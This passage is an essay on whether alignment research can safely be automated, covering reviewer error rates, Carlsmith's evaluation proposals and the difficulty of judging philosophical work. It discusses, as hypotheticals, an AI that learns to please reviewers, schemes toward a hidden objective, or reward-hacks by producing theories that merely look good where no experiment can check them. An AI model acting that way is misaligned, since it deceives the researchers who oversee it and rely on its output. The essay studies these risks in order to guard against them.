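Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 definitions of agency, of which 100 are good, and reviewers accept 90 of the good ones. The value of what they accept then depends on how often a bad definition gets past them:

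| Bad definitions that reviewers accept | Total accepted | Share of accepted definitions that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 10% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,040 | 2% |

A faster AI would produce more good definitions but would not improve any of these percentages. If it had learned to please the reviewers, the percentages would move towards those in the bottom row.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks people can automate experimental research first, then use it to improve their evaluation methods. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them alone can find them with AI help. They could also hide recent results from a model and test whether non-experts can use it to rediscover them. For instance, they could ask a model trained only on text from 2014 or earlier to work out what is wrong with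 Pareto optimality as a standard for AIXI.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had found very different numbers for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed. Somebody has to work out whether such numbers measure the same thing before more measurements can help. Carlsmith agreed that scientists need this kind of thinking, but said that experiments can then help show whether they got it right. A worry in the discussion that is harder to answer is that even if people can verify every insight an AI offers, they may not know how many important ones it has missed.

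*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan that starts by building AI agents for experimental safety work and confirming that they are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Its definition of scheming excludes isolated cases of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by cheating. An agent that isn't scheming could therefore still learn to write theories that merely look good, and such cheating would be hardest to notice where nobody can run an experiment.

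Norms may be the most difficult case. A follow-up essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, raises the possibility that human-like philosophy is especially hard to evaluate, and that parts of it are specific to humans rather than objectively correct. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can often agree that a particular step in an argument is invalid, so they could test whether an AI spots such steps, but they can't test in the same way whether it picks the right number of boxes. The AI would probably learn to take both boxes if most of its teachers were decision theorists, and one if most were LessWrong users.
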